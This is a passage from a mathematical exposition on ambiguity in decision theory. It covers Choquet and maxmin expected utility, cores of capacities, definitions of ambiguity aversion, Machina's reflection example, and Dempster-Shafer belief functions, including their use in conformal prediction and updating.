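A preference belongs to both theories exactly when its capacity is supermodular and C is the core of that capacity. This follows from the earlier result that only the cores of supermodular capacities have lower expectations that are Choquet integrals.

Gilboa and Marinacci suggest two acts that show a preference maxmin allows and Choquet expected utility does not. On three states, let f have utilities (0, 10, 20) and g have (4, 10, 14). We can complete the example by letting C be all averages of the measures (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). The expected utilities of f under the two measures are 9 and 10, and those of g are 9.4 and 9, so each act is worth 9 under maxmin. Their even mixture, (2, 10, 17), is worth 9.2. But f and g are comonotonic, so a Choquet maximiser who is indifferent between them must also be indifferent between f and the mixture. Under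 maxmin, acts that rank the states alike can still hedge each other if different measures are worst for them.

The two fair coins that may be linked give an example of a preference in the other direction. Suppose a person values bets by their Choquet integrals with respect to the coins' capacity. A bet on heads is then worth 1/2 for either coin. The even mixture of the two bets pays 1 for two heads and 1/2 for one head, but its integral is only 1/4, so the person prefers either bet to the mixture. Maxmin expected utility excludes this preference, because its uncertainty aversion axiom says that a mixture of two equally good bets can't be worse than either one.

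Ellsberg's choices cannot show whether someone maximises minimum expected utility over a set of priors C or Choquet expected utility with the lower envelope of C as the capacity. The two rules rank bets with two outcomes identically, so a test needs bets with at least three.

### Which mixtures a person must like

Each main condition on a Choquet maximiser's capacity corresponds to a preference for certain mixtures of equally good acts. All payoffs are in utility.

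Consider first mixtures that remove all uncertainty. Let the events A form a balanced collection with weights λ(A), and let Λ be the sum of the weights. The act 1_A − ν(A), a bet on A minus the value of that bet, is worth 0 for every A. If we mix these acts in proportion to their weights, the mixture pays

(1 − Σ λ(A) ν(A)) / Λ

in every state. A person who never finds a sure mixture worse than its ingredients must value it at 0 or more, which gives the inequality for that collection. So the capacity is balanced. Conversely, if p is in the core, acts worth v each have expected utilities of at least v under p, and so does any mixture of them. If the mixture is constant, its expected utility is its value.

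In *Diversification, convex preferences and non-empty core in the Choquet expected utility model*, Chateauneuf and Tallon (2002) call this preference "sure diversification" and prove that it is equivalent to a non-empty core in the Anscombe–Aumann setting. A person with the capacity S(0, 5/6) lacks this preference, because they value each bet on a pair of states at 5/6, but mixing the three bets equally gives a sure 2/3.

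A person never finds mixtures with at most two different payoffs worse if and only if the capacity is exact. The same argument shows this, with Schmeidler's criterion in place of the balanced collections. *Binary Diversification Characterizes Exact Capacities* is about this link.

For mixtures in general, we mix 1_A − ν(A) and 1_B − ν(B) half and half. The result is worth

½ [ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) − ν(A) − ν(B)],

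and requiring this to be at least 0 for all A and B is supermodularity. In the other direction, a supermodular capacity has a superadditive integral, so no mixture is worse than its equally good ingredients. This is Schmeidler's theorem that uncertainty aversion holds exactly when the capacity is supermodular.

| Mixtures never worse than their equally good ingredients | Condition | Example that fails the next condition |
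|---|---|---|
| constant mixtures | balanced | S(0, 0.6) |
| mixtures with at most two payoffs | exact | two linked coins |
| all mixtures | supermodular | |

With S(0, 0.6), for instance, bets on {1, 2} and {1, 3} are worth 0.6 each. An even mixture of the two pays (1, 1/2, 1/2) and is worth 0.5, but an equal mixture of the bets on all three pairs pays 2/3 in every state.

If the payoffs are amounts of money and the mixtures are portfolios, attitudes to risk also matter. Chateauneuf and Tallon show that a general preference for diversification then requires a supermodular capacity and a concave utility function. Sure diversification still implies a non-empty core, but the converse requires concave utility. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) points out that liking diversification is equivalent to risk aversion under expected utility, but not in other theories.

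### What should count as ambiguity aversion

Schmeidler defined ambiguity aversion as a liking for all mixtures of acts, and his definition became the usual one. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, consider it too strong. They compare two people with the same utility function and call the second more ambiguity averse than the first if the second prefers a sure payoff to an act whenever the first does. They then call a person ambiguity averse if he or she is more ambiguity averse than some expected-utility maximiser.

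For a Choquet maximiser, this means that some probability measure p satisfies ∫ f dν ≤ E_p(f) for every payoff function f. The measures that satisfy this condition are exactly those in the core. A Choquet maximiser is therefore ambiguity averse in this sense if and only if the core is non-empty, and the core is the set of beliefs of all the expected-utility maximisers who could serve as the standard of comparison. Maxmin maximisers are always ambiguity averse, and for them this set is C.

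If two Choquet maximisers have the same utility, the more ambiguity averse is the one whose capacity is lower on every event. For two maxmin maximisers, it is the one whose set of probability measures contains the other's. (Gilboa and Marinacci's survey prints this inclusion the wrong way round.) Two Choquet maximisers can differ in ambiguity aversion even when their capacities have the same core. For example, S(1/3, 1/3) and the uniform measure both have the uniform measure as their only core member, but a bet on a pair of states is worth 1/3 under S(1/3, 1/3) and 2/3 under the uniform measure.

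Two people also have no bet that both would strictly prefer to take if they have linear utility and their cores share a measure p. In a bet where one wins what the other loses, their expected gains under p sum to zero, so at least one of them has an expected gain of zero or less. That person's Choquet integral is no higher than this expected gain. For a large economy of Choquet maximisers, *Sharing beliefs and the absence of betting* proves that efficient allocations give everyone full insurance if and only if all the cores have a measure in common. Expected-utility maximisers would need identical beliefs for the same result.

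Ghirardato and Marinacci support their definition with a capacity for Ellsberg's urn that gives red 1/3, black and yellow 7/24 each, "black or yellow" 2/3, and the other two pairs 1/2. Someone with these weights makes both of Ellsberg's choices, and the core contains the uniform measure. But the capacity is not superadditive, and therefore not supermodular, because the weights of red and black sum to 15/24 while "red or black" gets only 12/24. More generally, if a capacity gives red 1/3 and "black or yellow" 2/3, and treats black and yellow alike, its core is non-empty exactly when black gets no more weight than red and "red or black" no more than "black or yellow". In this urn, at least, a non-empty core matches Ellsberg's idea of ambiguity aversion better than supermodularity does.

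Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, argues that supermodularity is not even sufficient for uncertainty aversion. His example assigns 1/12 to red, 1/6 each to black and the third colour, 1/3 to the pair without red, and 1/2 to each of the other pairs. This capacity is supermodular, but a person with it reverses both of Ellsberg's choices.

Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that such a person does not treat red as an event of known probability, since the weights of red and its complement sum to only 5/12. If the weights summed to 1, every p in the core would match the capacity on both events. Preferring each of black and yellow to red would then require p(yellow) to be greater than p(red), while preferring "red or black" to "black or yellow" would require p(yellow) to be less than p(red). These preferences therefore could not all hold if the core were non-empty.

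Epstein's definition changes both parts of the comparison. The modeller first specifies which events are unambiguous, then compares people by how they rank other acts against all acts that depend only on those events, not just against sure payoffs. The standard of neutrality also widens to include anyone who assigns a probability to every event and judges an act solely by the probabilities of its outcomes, even if they do not maximise expected utility. These changes are meant to avoid mistaking an unusual attitude to known chances for an attitude to ambiguity.

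This separation depends on having enough unambiguous events. Take an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person for whom a bet of 1 on either colour is worth 1/4. If there are no other events, the person could be assigning 1/2 to each colour and discounting all even chances to 1/4, and so would count as neutral by Epstein's standard. We could test this with a fair coin. If a bet of 1 on heads is also worth 1/4, the discount has nothing to do with ambiguity, but if it is worth 1/2, ambiguity explains the difference. Ghirardato and Marinacci prefer a definition that works without the coin, and they accept that their "ambiguity aversion" may therefore include a dislike of chance in general.

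A more recent objection concerns the mixtures themselves. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, consider a bet that pays if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. Suppose a bet on either colour alone is worth 0.4. If the ball is drawn first, the person then faces an even chance whatever its colour, so the bet is worth 0.5. If the coin is tossed first, the person then faces a bet on a single colour, which is worth 0.4. The Anscombe–Aumann setting assumes that the ball is drawn first. When the coin is tossed first, mixing ambiguous bets by a coin toss gives no hedge, and ambiguity aversion appears as a dislike of letting an ambiguous event decide between two unambiguous bets.

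The order also matters in the laboratory, because experimenters often pay subjects for one of their choices, picked at random. Subjects who see the random pick as a hedge may not reveal how much they dislike ambiguity. This problem does not arise under Monet and Vergopoulos's reversed order.

### Distorted probabilities

People who know the probabilities may still weight them unevenly. Let ν(A) = g(P(A)), where P is a probability measure and g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. With n equally likely states, the core of ν is non-empty if and only if

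g(k/n) ≤ k/n for k = 1, …, n − 1.

If these inequalities hold, P is in the core. Conversely, suppose some q is in the core. The capacity of an event depends only on how many states it contains, so rearranging q's probabilities among the states gives another member of the core. The average of all these rearrangements is P, and the core is convex, so it contains P.

A convex g makes ν supermodular, so the extreme points of the core are all the orderings of the increments g(k/n) − g((k − 1)/n). *Core of convex distortions of a probability* (2003) proves a continuous version, in which the extreme points of the core are the densities with the same distribution as the derivative of g.

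Measured distortions usually have another shape. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), asked 25 graduate students to choose between sure amounts and gambles with stated probabilities. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 per cent chance at $78. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve

g(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

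It lies above p for small probabilities and below p for large ones. Applied to equally likely states, it gives these weights:

| Number of states | Weight of each | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.186 | 1.86 |

The core is non-empty with two states but empty with three or more. This person would therefore count as ambiguity averse in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense in a test with two colours, but not in one with ten. The person is not ambiguity loving in their sense either, because likely events have too little weight. By Epstein's standard the person is ambiguity neutral, because nothing here is ambiguous.

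### Event weights when the probabilities are unknown

Mohammed Abdellaoui, Aurélien Baillon, Laetitia Placido and Peter Wakker measured similar curves for ambiguous events in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2011). One urn held eight balls, each a different colour. Another also held eight balls, but some colours could be repeated and others missing. If a subject is equally willing to bet on any colour, each colour can be assigned a subjective probability of 1/8, even in the second urn. The sure amounts that subjects consider as good as bets on one or more colours then reveal the weights they give to probabilities of 1/8, 2/8 and so on.

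The typical curve again overweighted unlikely events and underweighted likely ones, and subjects were generally more pessimistic about the unknown urn. Subjects differed, so no single curve describes them all. But the core is empty for any subject who gives each of the eight colours a weight above 1/8, however pessimistic that subject is about larger events.

This is a problem for maxmin expected utility as a description of behaviour, and for any Choquet model that assumes a non-empty core. A person who judges bets by their worst case over a set of measures can't give eight exclusive events weights that sum to more than 1. The Choquet integral is defined even when the core is empty, and some models allow for this. In one that Gilboa and Marinacci describe, the value of an act is a weighted average of its expected utility, its best outcome and its worst outcome. If the weights on the first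 two are α and β, every event other than ∅ and Ω has capacity αP(A) + β. With n states, the capacities of the single states sum to α + nβ, so the core is non-empty only if β ≤ (1 − α)/n, which fails for any positive β once n is large enough.

### Machina's reflection example

Dropping the core does not save Choquet expected utility from a problem that Mark Machina raised in 2009. Half of the balls in an urn are marked 1 or 2, and the other half are marked 3 or 4. Nothing else is known about the proportions. These four acts pay the following amounts in thousands of dollars:

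| Act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| g | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| f′ | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| g′ | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Reversing the order of the states turns f into f′ and g into g′. The reversal doesn't change the information about the urn, so someone who prefers f to g should prefer f′ to g′.

A Choquet maximiser can't do this. Both f and g pay at least 4 on {1, 2, 3} and differ only in where they pay 8, so f is better exactly when ν({2}) > ν({3}). Likewise, f′ and g′ both pay at least 4 on {2, 3, 4}, and f′ is better exactly when ν({3}) > ν({2}). The two preferences contradict each other for every capacity, whether or not it has a core, and only indifference is consistent with the symmetry.

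Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido tested the example with bets in *Betting on Machina's reflection example* (2010). More than 70 per cent of their subjects violated the Choquet prediction. The more common violation was to prefer g and g′, which confine the ambiguity to one half of the urn.

Maxmin expected utility does not explain that pattern either. Set the utilities of 0, 4 and 8 to 0, 1 and v, with v > 1. Every measure in C gives {1, 2} a probability of 1/2, so the expected utilities are

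f: 1/2 + (v − 1) p({2}) + p({3})

g: 1/2 + v p({3}).

By symmetry, p({2}) and p({3}) have the same smallest value over C, say m. The worst case for g is 1/2 + vm, and f is never below that. A maxmin maximiser therefore never prefers g to f, but may prefer f to g if no measure in C minimises both probabilities at once. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido showed in 2011 that several other leading models of ambiguity also fail on Machina's examples.

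## Belief functions and their cores

In Ellsberg's urn, the evidence consists of two pieces, a probability of 1/3 for red and a probability of 2/3 for "black or yellow" as a whole. In Machina's urn, the pieces are a probability of 1/2 for {1, 2} and 1/2 for {3, 4}. A belief function is a capacity made up entirely of such pieces.

### Masses and how to recover them

The mass function m lists the pieces. It gives each non-empty event A a number m(A), which belongs to A as a whole and not to any smaller event, and

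ν(B) = Σ m(A), summing over the events A contained in B.

Every capacity has exactly one mass function, because we can work upwards from small events. The mass of a single state is its capacity. The mass of a larger event is what remains of its capacity after we subtract the masses of all smaller events inside it. Written out in full, this gives the inversion formula

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) ν(B), summing over the events B contained in A,

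where |A| is the number of states in A. To check the formula, add up its values for all the events inside some event C. For each B other than C, the positive and negative copies of ν(B) cancel, so the total is ν(C).

For S(a, b), the formula gives mass a to each single state, b − 2a to each pair and 1 − 3b + 3a to Ω. In S(0.2, 0.5), these masses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

For each event A, the unanimity game u_A gives 1 to every event that contains A and 0 to all others. It represents the beliefs of a person who knows only that the state is in A. Every capacity is the sum of the games u_A, each multiplied by the mass of A, and Marinacci and Montrucchio describe these masses as the capacity's coordinates. A belief function has non-negative masses that sum to 1, so it is a weighted average of the beliefs that these games represent.

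The conjugate of a belief function ν is its plausibility function, ν̄(B) = 1 − ν(Bᶜ). Subtracting ν(Bᶜ) removes the masses of the events contained in Bᶜ, so the plausibility of B is the total mass of the events that share at least one state with B. In the urn, black has belief 0 and plausibility 2/3.

### Dempster's multivalued map

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, obtained these functions from ordinary probabilities. He started with a probability measure on a source space X and a map Γ that sends each source outcome x to a set Γ(x) of states. If x occurs, the true state is somewhere in Γ(x). The lower probability of an event B is the probability that Γ(x) lies inside B, in which case B is certain. The upper probability is the probability that Γ(x) has a state in common with B, in which case B is possible. (If Γ(x) is empty for some x,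 Dempster discards those outcomes and rescales the rest, which matters when one combines sources.)

The mass of A is the probability that Γ(x) = A, so the lower probability is a belief function. Any belief function arises in this way, because we can use the events as source outcomes and draw A with probability m(A). A map like Γ is called a random set. If every Γ(x) contains just one state, Γ is an ordinary random variable, and the belief function is its distribution.

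In the urn, the source outcomes are "red" and "not red", with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and Γ sends "not red" to {black, yellow}. S(0.2, 0.5) could come from a poll of ten voters about three candidates. Two voters are committed to each candidate, one voter is undecided between each pair of candidates, and one is undecided among all three. A randomly chosen voter votes for candidate 1 or 2 with probability at least 0.5, because four voters are committed to one of them and a fifth is choosing between them.

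Dempster developed the idea for statistics. One example is in his 1966 paper, reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu 2007). Suppose T of n sampled people belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2, and we want to predict the next person's category. Imagine that each person has a hidden number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and belongs to category 1 if the number is below an unknown threshold. The sample's n hidden numbers divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, and the next person's number is equally likely to fall in any of them.

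If the person's value falls in one of the T lowest gaps, the person belongs to category 1 wherever the threshold is. If it falls in one of the n − T highest gaps, the person belongs to category 2. The remaining gap contains the threshold, so a person whose value falls there could belong to either category. Category 1 therefore has belief T/(n + 1) and plausibility (T + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if T = 7 and n = 9, these are 0.7 and 0.8. This requires no prior distribution for the threshold, but the belief and plausibility differ by 1/(n + 1).

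Shafer's 1976 book developed the theory as an account of evidence, and the computer scientist Jeff Barnett named it "Dempster-Shafer" in 1981. Its interpretation is still disputed. In their foreword to the volume, Dempster and Shafer write that some authors, including Philippe Smets, have tried to separate it from probability, while they themselves regard it as a way of using probability.

### Total monotonicity

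We can also recognise a belief function without calculating its masses. A capacity is totally monotone if, for every k ≥ 2 and all events A₁, …, A_k,

ν(A₁∪…∪A_k) ≥ Σ ν(Aᵢ) − Σ ν(Aᵢ∩Aⱼ) + Σ ν(Aᵢ∩Aⱼ∩Aₗ) − …,

where the sums run over single events, pairs, triples and so on. For a probability measure this is an equality, the inclusion–exclusion formula. For k = 2 it is the supermodular inequality.

A capacity is totally monotone if and only if its masses are all non-negative. To prove this, we count how often the mass of an event C appears on the right-hand side. If C lies inside exactly j of the events Aᵢ, its mass appears j times in the first sum, j(j − 1)/2 times in the second, and so on. With alternating signs, these numbers add up to 1 whenever j is at least 1. The right-hand side is therefore the total mass of the events that lie inside at least one Aᵢ. The left-hand side is the total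 mass of the events inside the union, so

left-hand side − right-hand side = total mass of the events that lie inside the union but not inside any single Aᵢ.

If no mass is negative, this difference cannot be negative. Conversely, take an event A with k ≥ 2 states and let A₁, …, A_k be the events obtained by removing one state from A. Their union is A, and the only event inside A that none of them contains is A itself. The difference is then m(A), so total monotonicity makes m(A) non-negative. The mass of a single state is its capacity, which is never negative.

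Taking k = 2 gives the earlier result that every belief function is supermodular, and therefore exact with a non-empty core.

If a capacity depends only on the number of states in an event, we can quickly test whether it is a belief function. We list its values for 0, 1, 2, … states, then take their differences, the differences of those differences, and so on. Marinacci and Montrucchio show that the first entry in the kth row of differences is the mass of each event with k states. For example, S(0, 1/2) has the values 0, 0, 1/2, 1. Its first differences are 0, 1/2, 1/2, its second differences are 1/2, 0, and its third difference is −1/2. The capacity is supermodular because its second differences are non-negative, but it is not a belief function because the third difference is a negative mass.

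Squaring the uniform measure on three states gives S(1/9, 4/9). Its rows start with 1/9, 2/9 and 0, so it is a belief function. More generally, the square of any probability measure p is a belief function, because p(A)² is the probability that the random set of states drawn in two independent draws from p is contained in A.

### The core as divisions of mass

The core of a belief function is the set of probability measures we can get by dividing each mass m(A) among the states in A. For example, if m(A) is the share of voters who have narrowed their choice to the candidates in A, the core contains all the results that their eventual choices could produce, if we allow them to choose at random.

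Every such division is in the core because the mass of an event inside B stays inside B however we divide it, so B receives at least ν(B).

For the converse, we only need to show that every corner of the core is a division, since an average of divisions is a division. Belief functions are supermodular, so the corners are the marginal vectors. When we add a state ω to those already in the order, the capacity rises by the masses of all the events that ω completes. A marginal vector therefore gives each event's mass entirely to whichever of its states comes last in the order. With the order 1, 2, 3 in the poll, state 1 gets only its own 0.2. State 2 gets its own 0.2 and the 0.1 of {1, 2}. State 3 gets its own 0.2 and the masses of {1, 3}, {2, 3} and Ω. This gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), one of the six corners of the hexagon.

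Schollmeyer, in *On the Number and Characterization of the Extreme Points of the Core*, credits this description to a 1989 paper by Alain Chateauneuf and Jean-Yves Jaffray, but Dempster had proved it in 1967. Dempster showed that every payoff function has the same smallest and largest expected values over the divisions as over the core, so the two sets, being closed and convex, are identical.

Different divisions can produce the same measure. Suppose the voter undecided between 1 and 2 chooses 1, and the voter undecided among all three chooses 2. If these two voters swap their choices, the totals stay the same.

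The masses also determine the shape of the core. Dividing the mass of a pair between its two states in every possible way gives a line segment. When Ω has three states, dividing its mass among them gives a small copy of the whole triangle of probability measures. The core is the sum of these pieces. In the poll, each segment contributes 0.1 to two opposite sides of the hexagon, and the small triangle adds another 0.1 to one side of each opposite pair. The hexagon's sides therefore alternate between lengths of 0.1 and 0.2, where length is the amount of probability that moves from one state to another along the side.

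### An integral made of minima

The Choquet integral of a payoff function f has a simple form in terms of masses:

∫ f dν = Σ m(A) × (the lowest value of f on A).

For a fixed f, the integral is a weighted sum of values of ν, so it is linear in the capacity, and it is enough to compute it for each unanimity game u_A. The set of states where f is at least t has weight 1 under u_A if it contains all of A, and weight 0 otherwise. The integral is therefore the largest t for which f is at least t on all of A, which is the minimum of f on A.

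For f = (2, 1, 0) and S(0.2, 0.5), the single states contribute 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 0.6. The pair {1, 2} contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Every other event contains state 3, where f is 0, so it contributes nothing. The total is 0.7, as before.

Marinacci and Montrucchio read the formula as an ordinary integral on a larger space, whose points are the non-empty events. The masses form an additive measure there, and f is replaced by the function that assigns to each event the lowest payoff of f on that event. This holds for every capacity, but the measure takes negative values if some masses are negative.

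When the masses are non-negative, it is easy to see why the integral is the lower expectation. The expected value of f is smallest when each mass goes entirely to the state in its event where f is lowest. The choice for one event does not restrict the choice for another, so a single division can make them all. Sending each mass to the state where f is highest gives the upper expectation, which in the poll is 0.6 + 0.1 × (2 + 2 + 1) + 0.1 × 2 = 1.3.

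*Robust optimization with belief functions* uses both sums to choose a plan whose cost depends on an uncertain scenario. The chosen plan minimises α times the upper expected cost plus 1 − α times the lower expected cost, where α measures pessimism. The formulas replace a search over probability measures with a sum that has one term for each event of positive mass, so they are much easier to compute when there are few such events. Finding the best plan is still NP-hard for every α below 1, even when the costs and constraints are linear. The fully pessimistic case, α = 1, is easier because a maximum of linear costs is a convex function of the plan, whereas a minimum generally is not.

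### Bounds that no belief function can express

The bounds of S(0, 1/2) simply mean that no state has a probability above 1/2, but no belief function can express them because the mass on Ω is negative. Dempster used the same example in 1967 to show that his construction does not cover every set of measures defined by bounds on events.

No random set could produce these bounds. The set would have to lie inside each pair of states with probability 1/2. It could not lie inside two pairs at once, because it would then be a single state, which has probability 0. The three cases would therefore be mutually exclusive, but their probabilities would add up to 1.5.

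The shape of the core also shows that S(0, 1/2) is not a belief function. On three states, mass on a pair lengthens two opposite sides of the core equally, while positive mass on Ω lengthens only the sides where some state has its lowest probability. In the core of a belief function, each of these sides is therefore at least as long as the side opposite. The core of S(0, 1/2) is a triangle with sides of length 1/2 where a state has its highest probability. Where a state has its lowest probability, the triangle has only a corner.

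The mass of Ω in S(0, b) is 1 − 3b, so this capacity is a belief function only for b ≤ 1/3, although it is supermodular for b ≤ 1/2.

When the information consists of a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, give a sufficient condition for a belief function to match it. The bounds must be coherent, meaning that some compatible measure attains each of them, and for n states they must satisfy

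(sum of upper bounds) + (n − 2) × (sum of lower bounds) ≥ n − 1.

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is then the mass of Ω. With a lower bound of 0.2 and an upper bound of 0.5 on each of three states, the sides are 2.1 and 2, so Ω has mass 0.1. With bounds of 0 and 0.5, the sides are 1.5 and 2, so the inequality fails.

A belief function can match the probability bounds on every single state and still exclude probability measures that those bounds allow. In one example, four states each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. A belief function with mass 0.2 on each state and 0.1 on each of {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives every state exactly these bounds, but it also fixes the probability of {1, 2} at 0.5, which the original bounds do not. For the payoffs (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9), the lowest expected value is 0.52 under the original bounds and 0.56 over the core of this belief function,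 so someone who used the belief function would overestimate the lowest expected value.

Sangalli and colleagues use belief functions for prediction in chains of variables, where each variable depends only on the one before it and the probabilities are known only within bounds. If the bounds on the first variable satisfy their condition, and one uses the mass function that also matches the bounds on larger events, the predicted interval for the next variable always contains the exact one. They conclude, however, that outside special settings the intervals are often too wide to be of practical use. For example, when mass is assigned to a pair of starting states that each give an outcome a probability of at least 0.8, the exact method gives a lower bound of 0.8. The belief-function method multiplies the two bounds and gets 0.64, because it treats the information about each starting state as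 coming from an independent source.

Dempster restricted himself to belief functions because a single underlying probability measure allows a stricter rule for conditioning and for combining independent sources. Without that reason, the restriction might seem arbitrary, since he accepted that any closed convex set of measures could be reasonable for a person who only wants to bet consistently.

### Nested evidence

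A belief function whose masses all lie on nested events is called a necessity measure. It can represent evidence that supports the same conclusion with varying precision. Equivalently, a necessity measure's value at A∩B is always the smaller of its values at A and B. Its conjugate, a possibility measure, gives each event the highest plausibility of any state in it. For example, if the masses are 0.5 on {1}, 0.3 on {1, 2} and 0.2 on {1, 2, 3}, then states 1, 2 and 3 have plausibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so {2, 3} has plausibility 0.5.

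The core of a necessity measure on n states can be described with at most n − 1 inequalities instead of 2ⁿ − 2. The belief in an event B equals the belief in the largest of the nested events inside B, so the bounds on the nested events imply all the others. In the example, the core is given by p({1}) ≥ 0.5 and p({1, 2}) ≥ 0.8.

There are also fewer corners, and Schollmeyer counts them exactly. At a corner, each mass goes entirely to the state of its event that comes last in some order. Consider two consecutive nested events. If the last state of the larger event is also in the smaller one, it must be the last state there too. So the mass of the larger event either goes to one of the newly added states or follows the mass of the smaller event. If the events with positive mass are A₁ ⊂ A₂ ⊂ … ⊂ A_k, and each Aᵢ adds dᵢ new states to the one before it, the number of corners is

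|A₁| × (d₂ + 1) × (d₃ + 1) × … × (d_k + 1).

The example has 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 corners: (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Each corner has |A_k| − 1 neighbours, so the number of edges is half the number of corners times |A_k| − 1. Schollmeyer's own example has masses on {5}, {4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, which gives 6 corners and 9 edges. The numbers of corners and edges are the same for any positive masses. With n states there can be at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ corners. For ten states the limit is 512, while the core of a supermodular capacity can have 10!, or about 3.6 million.

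Nested events arise in conformal prediction, a method for attaching error guarantees to a machine-learning classifier's output. The method gives each possible label for a new input a p-value, which measures how well the label fits compared with earlier labeled examples. The prediction set at error level t contains the labels with p-values above t. If the new example is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so that their order carries no information, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − t. Raising t can only remove labels, so the sets are nested.

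In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026), Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues treat the p-values as plausibilities, after raising the largest to 1 so that the core is not empty. P-values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 then give the necessity measure above. In Dempster's terms, the source outcome is an error level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the map sends it to the prediction set at that level. At level 0.3 this set is {1, 2}, which is also the smallest event whose lower probability is at least 0.7, since {1, 2} has 0.8 and {1} has 0.5. Michele Caprio and colleagues established this match between prediction sets and cores in 2025 for full conformal prediction, and Chau and colleagues extend it to the common version that sets aside data for calibration.

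The core provides finer measures of uncertainty than the size of a single prediction set. At error level 0.05, the p-values (1, 0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.06, 0.06) both give a set of three labels, although the second case favours the first label much more clearly. One measure is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. This equals the second-largest p-value, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Another is the sum of m(A) log₂|A|, the average logarithm of the size of the prediction set over all error levels. It is about 0.62 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Both measures can be computed in a single pass through the sorted p-values, even though the core is defined by bounds on exponentially many events.

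In classification experiments, these measures often ranked inputs by uncertainty better than set size did when the task was to decide which predictions to withhold or to detect a change in the data. How they compared with scores based on the classifier's probabilities depended on the task and on how the p-values were constructed. The error guarantee holds on average over inputs, so the core for a particular input need not contain the true probabilities of its labels. An input for which every label has a low p-value may be unlike anything in the earlier data, and raising the largest p-value to 1 hides this. Chau and colleagues prove that several common constructions for predicting numbers instead of labels give every input the same core, so no measure based on the core can distinguish hard inputs from easy ones.

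## Updating and combining belief functions

There are two ways to rule out candidate 3 in the poll of ten voters, where each candidate has two committed supporters and the other four voters are undecided.

We might wait until after the vote and look only at the people who did not vote for candidate 3. Candidate 1's share of them is lowest when the voter undecided between 1 and 3 chooses 3, and the other three undecided voters choose 2. Candidate 1 then has 2 of the 7 remaining votes. By symmetry, the highest share is 5/7.

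Alternatively, candidate 3 might withdraw before the vote. The voter undecided between 1 and 3 then votes for 1, the voter undecided between 2 and 3 votes for 2, and candidate 3's two supporters stay at home. Eight votes remain, and candidate 1 gets between 3 and 5 of them, a share of 3/8 to 5/8.

The first calculation applies Bayes's rule to every measure in the core. The second, which Dempster-Shafer theory uses, moves the masses.

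### Updating every measure in the core

Let B be the event that we learn, and let ν(A|B) be the smallest value of p(A|B) over the core of a belief function ν. If ν(B) > 0, then

ν(A|B) = ν(A∩B) / (ν(A∩B) + 1 − ν(A∪Bᶜ)).

The formula follows from writing p(A|B) as p(A∩B) / (p(A∩B) + p(Aᶜ∩B)). This ratio is smallest when p(A∩B) is as small as possible and p(Aᶜ∩B) is as large as possible. The smallest value of p(A∩B) is ν(A∩B). The largest value of p(Aᶜ∩B) is 1 − ν(A∪Bᶜ), because A∪Bᶜ is the complement of Aᶜ∩B. A single measure in the core attains both values, because A∩B lies inside A∪Bᶜ and the core of a supermodular capacity always contains a measure that agrees with the capacity on any given chain of sets. In the poll, the formula gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 1 − 0.5) = 2/7.

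Several people found this formula separately. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013), which circulated from 1989, traces it to a 1981 manuscript by Walley, two later papers and Dempster's 1967 article. Fagin and Halpern's main new result is that ν(·|B) is again a belief function, which is not obvious because lower envelopes generally aren't belief functions. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, credits Jaffray with the same result, and credits Walley, and Wasserman and Kadane, with similar results for supermodular capacities.

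Exactness alone does not make the formula correct. Suppose the two fair coins can be linked only weakly, so that the probability of two heads is between 1/8 and 3/8. Two tails always has the same probability as two heads, so if we learn that the coins landed the same way, every measure in the core gives two heads a probability of 1/2. The formula instead gives (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4, because it combines the smallest probability of two heads with the largest probability of two tails, and no measure in the core attains both.

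Even for belief functions, the new capacity can lose information. *Bayesian updating and belief functions* (Jaffray, 1992) examined the case where a belief function completely describes the initial set of measures. Pires reports the paper's finding that the updated belief function generally does not completely describe the updated set. For example, an urn contains 30 red balls, 30 black balls, and 30 that are yellow or white in an unknown proportion. If we learn that a drawn ball is not white, red and black still have equal probabilities, between 1/3 and 1/2, under every updated measure. The new lower envelope records the two ranges but not the equality, so its core also contains measures such as 1/2 for red, 1/3 for black and 1/6 for yellow.

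Suppose we also learn that the ball is not yellow. Red should have probability 1/2, since there are as many red balls as black ones. If we keep only the envelope after the first step, however, the formula gives red a lower bound of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 and an upper bound of 3/5. Learning "red or black" first would have given exactly 1/2. Fagin and Halpern observe that updates of this kind do not commute, and Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, counts this against their rule. The problem comes from replacing the set of measures with its envelope between the two steps. If we keep the set, Bayes's rule gives the same result in either order.

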